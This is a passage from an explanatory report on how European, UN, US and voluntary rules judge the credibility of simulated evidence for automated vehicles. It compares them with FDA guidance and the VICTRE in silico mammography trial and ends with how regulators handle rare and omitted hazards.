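The manufacturer then chooses measures for comparing simulated and real results, such as the detection rate, the car's position over time or the moment it starts to brake. It sets a threshold for each measure and shows that the simulator meets it. The regulation sets no numerical threshold that applies to all simulators, so the authority must judge whether the manufacturer's thresholds are strict enough. The omission is understandable, since an error of a few centimetres may matter when parking but not on a motorway.

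The manufacturer may validate the sensor models, the vehicle model or the complete simulator, and one of these can be enough. Validating only the sensor or vehicle models could miss errors that build up when they interact. For example, Stocco and colleagues found a difference in track position even though the steering commands matched. The authority may run physical tests of the complete simulator, which could reveal such errors, but it doesn't have to.

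The validation scenarios must cover, "to the maximum possible extent", the conditions in which the manufacturer will use the simulator. They must also be sufficient for the simulator to perform in the same way in scenarios outside the validated set. These requirements are hard to meet with a small set of physical tests. Steimle and colleagues cite a calculation that found 10³¹ possible test cases for one example set of scenarios, and 120 million after a reduction method was applied. They caution that such figures depend on many assumptions, but a manufacturer could stage only a tiny fraction of either number on a track.

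#### Uncertainty

In the last step, the manufacturer estimates how far the simulated results might be from the real ones. It considers uncertainty in the input data, the model's parameters and the model's structure, calculates how this uncertainty affects the result, and adds a safety margin if necessary.

Suppose a simulated car stops 0.5 metres from a pedestrian, and the three sources contribute standard deviations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres (invented numbers). If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

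√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.54 metres.

If the errors also follow a bell curve, the simulated car would have to stop at least 0.9 metres from the pedestrian (1.645 × 0.54) for the manufacturer to be 95% confident that the real car wouldn't touch them. The simulated stop at 0.5 metres would not be enough, even though it looked like a pass.

This margin covers only the uncertainty the team has recognised. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate the uncertainty in the model's structure. But if the models share a flaw, their results will agree and the calculated margin will be too small.

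### The United Nations rules

The UN's guidance on automated driving treats simulation, track tests and road tests as complementary. Simulation can cover many variations of a scenario, track tests can check selected ones with a real vehicle, and road tests expose the vehicle to unscripted traffic. The guidance adds an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after the vehicle goes into service. A 2024 draft turned the UN's safety guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual tests, according to *ADS* (2024), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

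The UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved two sets of rules in June 2026, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two sets have much the same technical content but different legal effects.

- *UN Regulation No. 185* is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of notification. It therefore can't take effect before early 2027.
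- *Global Technical Regulation No. 26* falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that its members established it on 24 June 2026, with the United States, the European Union and China among those voting in favour.

Both drafts require a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely more on the safety case, in-service monitoring and the manufacturer's safety management than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes the credibility of simulated evidence more important, because an assessor can't use a fixed set of tests to decide whether the car is safe.

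According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment proposed that manufacturers document each simulator's scope and limitations. Assessors may also run their own confirmatory tests. In a note explaining the draft, the European Commission wrote that these tests can be virtual if they stay within the simulator's scope and capability, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A virtual test run on the manufacturer's own simulator would share that simulator's errors. It could reveal a scenario the manufacturer had missed, but not a sensor effect the simulator doesn't model.

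Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A document on interpreting them was listed for the forum's November 2026 session, GlobalAutoRegs reports, and a working group planned to discuss the safety-case provisions in December. A separate UN discussion concerns whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. Open questions include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

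### Voluntary standards

Manufacturers can also follow industry standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Four of these standards are relevant to simulated evidence.

*UL 4600*, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It requires developers to support their safety claims with evidence and contains long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving. A developer that relies on simulation therefore has to justify trusting the simulator. The standard also calls for indicators that show when experience on the road contradicts a claim in the safety case. These indicators could reveal a hazard the simulator omitted.

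*ISO 34502* (2022) describes how to evaluate automated driving with scenarios. It focuses on critical situations that are reasonably foreseeable and in which a competent, careful driver could avoid a crash. Developers can use it to select cases systematically, including ones in which a sensor is impaired or another vehicle cuts in. But this selection leaves out hazards that nobody could reasonably foresee, even if they turn out to be common.

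*ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires developers to specify, as safety requirements, what their datasets should contain and to check that the datasets meet those requirements. For synthetic images, this means justifying their use for training or testing. *ISO/TS 5083* (2025) covers the design and testing of whole automated driving systems. It combines simulation with physical tests, and developers are expected to establish that a simulator is suitable for its intended use.

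None of these four standards sets a universal figure for how closely simulated and real results must agree, so a developer that follows all of them may still have to argue that its simulated fog, for example, is realistic enough.

### The United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and don't need type approval. No federal rule appears to require them to validate a simulator or submit simulated results before putting an automated car on the road. States can add their own conditions, and the federal regulator can order crash reports and, once a problem has appeared, seek a recall.

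The new global regulation could change this. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the US law firm Sidley, describes the draft as a framework built around the safety case instead of a single performance measure. Because the United States voted for the draft, it has to consider the regulation through its own rule-making process, but it doesn't have to adopt it.

### What medical regulators do

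The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further with medical devices. Its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, recommends that a manufacturer first state the question the model is meant to help answer and the model's role in answering it. The manufacturer then assesses *model risk*, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence of credibility should be.

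The FDA guidance resembles the European approach to vehicle simulators, including the two factors that determine how much scrutiny a model needs. But it is not binding, and it covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not standalone machine-learning models. A medical counterpart of a video-generating world model would therefore fall outside it.

FDA researchers have also tested whether a simulated trial could reproduce a human one. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography Using an In Silico Imaging Trial* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) reports the result of the simulated trial, VICTRE, which compared ordinary mammography with tomosynthesis, a technique that combines X-ray images from several angles.

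The researchers generated 2,986 virtual patients with a realistic mix of breast sizes and densities. In some patients, they inserted lesions, which were either masses or clusters of tiny calcium deposits (calcifications). One program simulated the path of the X-rays through each breast, and another read the resulting images in place of a radiologist.

They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that the reader gives a randomly chosen case with a lesion a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much tomosynthesis changed the AUC, with standard errors in brackets.

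| Type of lesion | Simulated trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcifications | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

Tomosynthesis did better with masses than with calcifications in both trials, so Badano and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent. But for calcifications, the simulated trial found an improvement and the human trial found a decline. The difference of 0.074 between them is about 2.3 times its standard error. If the true effects were equal, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The human result is too imprecise to show that tomosynthesis is worse for calcifications, but it doesn't support the improvement found in the simulation.

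The trial is still stronger evidence than most driving simulators have, because the researchers could compare the simulated result with a matching human trial. It also shows why a regulator should look at results for each type of case, since checking only whether tomosynthesis was better overall would have missed the disagreement about calcifications. Both types of lesion are familiar to radiologists, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method would work for a rare cancer with an unusual appearance.

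### Rare cases and omitted hazards

The European regulation comes closest to requiring validation on rare cases. Its definition of critical scenarios includes unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, and manufacturers must generate such scenarios beyond the ones it lists. They should not limit the values they use, such as a pedestrian's speed, to those recorded in databases. A manufacturer that simulates one of these scenarios must show that the simulator is valid "for the scenario concerned", including how its results correlate with physical tests.

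On a strict reading of the regulation, a manufacturer that has validated a simulator only in sunshine isn't entitled to use it for fog. But the regulation doesn't specify how many real tests in fog are enough. When scenes are hard to stage, the manufacturer will often have to validate the simulator on easier scenes and argue that the result carries over.

The rules on omissions mostly cover how to find them. The European regulation lists structured hazard analysis as a suitable method and includes a table of things a car may encounter, such as animals, debris and shopping carts. The dog that Koopman saw in the road would count as an animal in the lane, but the table has no entry for its leash. Identifying a simulator's limitations under the UN rules could reveal that it has no leashes, but only if someone checks for them.

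In April 2026, the engineering association SAE proposed letting UN assessors identify situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and request more evidence about them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Assessors would add their own imagination and experience to the manufacturer's, but this still wouldn't measure how many situations remain missing.

The most direct evidence about omissions comes after approval. European manufacturers have to report within a month any vehicle modification that fixes a newly identified, significant safety problem posing an unreasonable risk, and describe any scenarios they hadn't anticipated. They also have to report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios every year, as part of aggregated data per hour of operation or kilometre driven. If that rate stayed high, the authority would have reason to doubt that the original tests had covered enough, but a low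 rate would be less conclusive because some scenarios go unnoticed.
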